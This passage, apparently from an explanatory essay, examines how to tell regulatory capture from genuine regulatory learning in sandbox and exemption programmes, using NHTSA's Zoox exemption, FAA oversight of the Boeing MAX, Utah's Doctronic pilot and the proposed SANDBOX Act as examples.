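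NHTSA's phrase can be read innocently, because the agency widens Zoox's operating permission in stages, which has to depend on Zoox's technology. There is more reason to worry about the first national standards for driving software. NHTSA is paying for a $5 million project on them, which it runs with an industry consortium. If Zoox's reports are the agency's main source of data, the standards could end up resembling what Zoox already does. However, Zoox wants NHTSA to rewrite the old equipment rules for everyone, which a firm trying to keep its privilege would oppose. Cyclists, disability groups and road safety organisations also supported its application, so support was not limited to the industry.

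Regulators differ in who can overrule the experts. At the FAA, managers overruled specialists inside the agency. NHTSA's administrator decides on car exemptions, and outside the agency only a court has a formal right to reverse a refusal. In Utah, the medical board can only advise, so the state was free to refuse its request for a halt. The refusal shows that the board had little power, but doesn't show that the state was serving Doctronic. The SANDBOX Act would go furthest, because a firm that the agency turned down would need to persuade only one White House official.

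Some political ties are public. Amazon, Zoox's owner, gave $1 million to President Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, which had to report its donors, and NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption the following year. But Google and Meta gave the same amount. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, yet an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab opened in September 2026. These facts justify questions about who spoke to whom, but on their own they don't show that money changed a decision.

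US law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter, under broad topics. They don't have to list the meetings and donations that accompanied a particular exemption. The SANDBOX Act would make applicants disclose their directors' criminal convictions, but not their political donations. A short disclosure of meetings and donations with each application would cost very little and would remove some of the suspicion of honest firms.

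### How to tell capture from learning

A regulator may extend a firm's permission and praise its product whether it is learning from the trial or has been captured by the firm. To tell which, outsiders need evidence that would look different in the two cases.

Refusal rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they are also the easiest to misread. The FCA now accepts few sandbox applications, which could reflect high standards or a shortage of case officers. An agency that approves nearly everything may have discouraged weak applicants from applying. It would be more useful to know how many applications an agency refused on safety grounds after its specialists had examined the product. Agencies should also count withdrawn applications, since General Motors and Boeing both withdrew theirs before any refusal.

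Published reasons are better evidence, particularly when a regulator changes its mind. NHTSA has to explain its exemptions in the *Federal Register*. Utah published its refusal to suspend the pilot, so anyone can see that it answered the board's complaint about patient safety more fully than the one about consultation. When managers overrule their specialists, the agency should publish the specialists' view alongside the decision. The MAX investigators had to get the specialists' views from career officials and internal records.

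Outside reviewers help only if the firm doesn't choose or pay them, and if they can publish what they find. Utah's independent review of Doctronic's data could be a good example once the state releases it. The Boeing survey suggests asking reviewers directly and in confidence whether anyone has pressed them to approve.

How regulators respond to safety incidents can also be evidence of capture. NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption soon after one of the company's cars drove into a fire scene. That decision is defensible because Zoox had reported the incident promptly and updated every car. The case for capture will be stronger if the agency widens Zoox's permission again after a worse incident without saying what it learned from the first.

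The last sign is whether rivals benefit. After a successful trial, the regulator should change the rule for every firm or explain why it can't. If the same company still holds the only exemption years later and the old rule keeps its competitors out, the result is close to what Stigler described.
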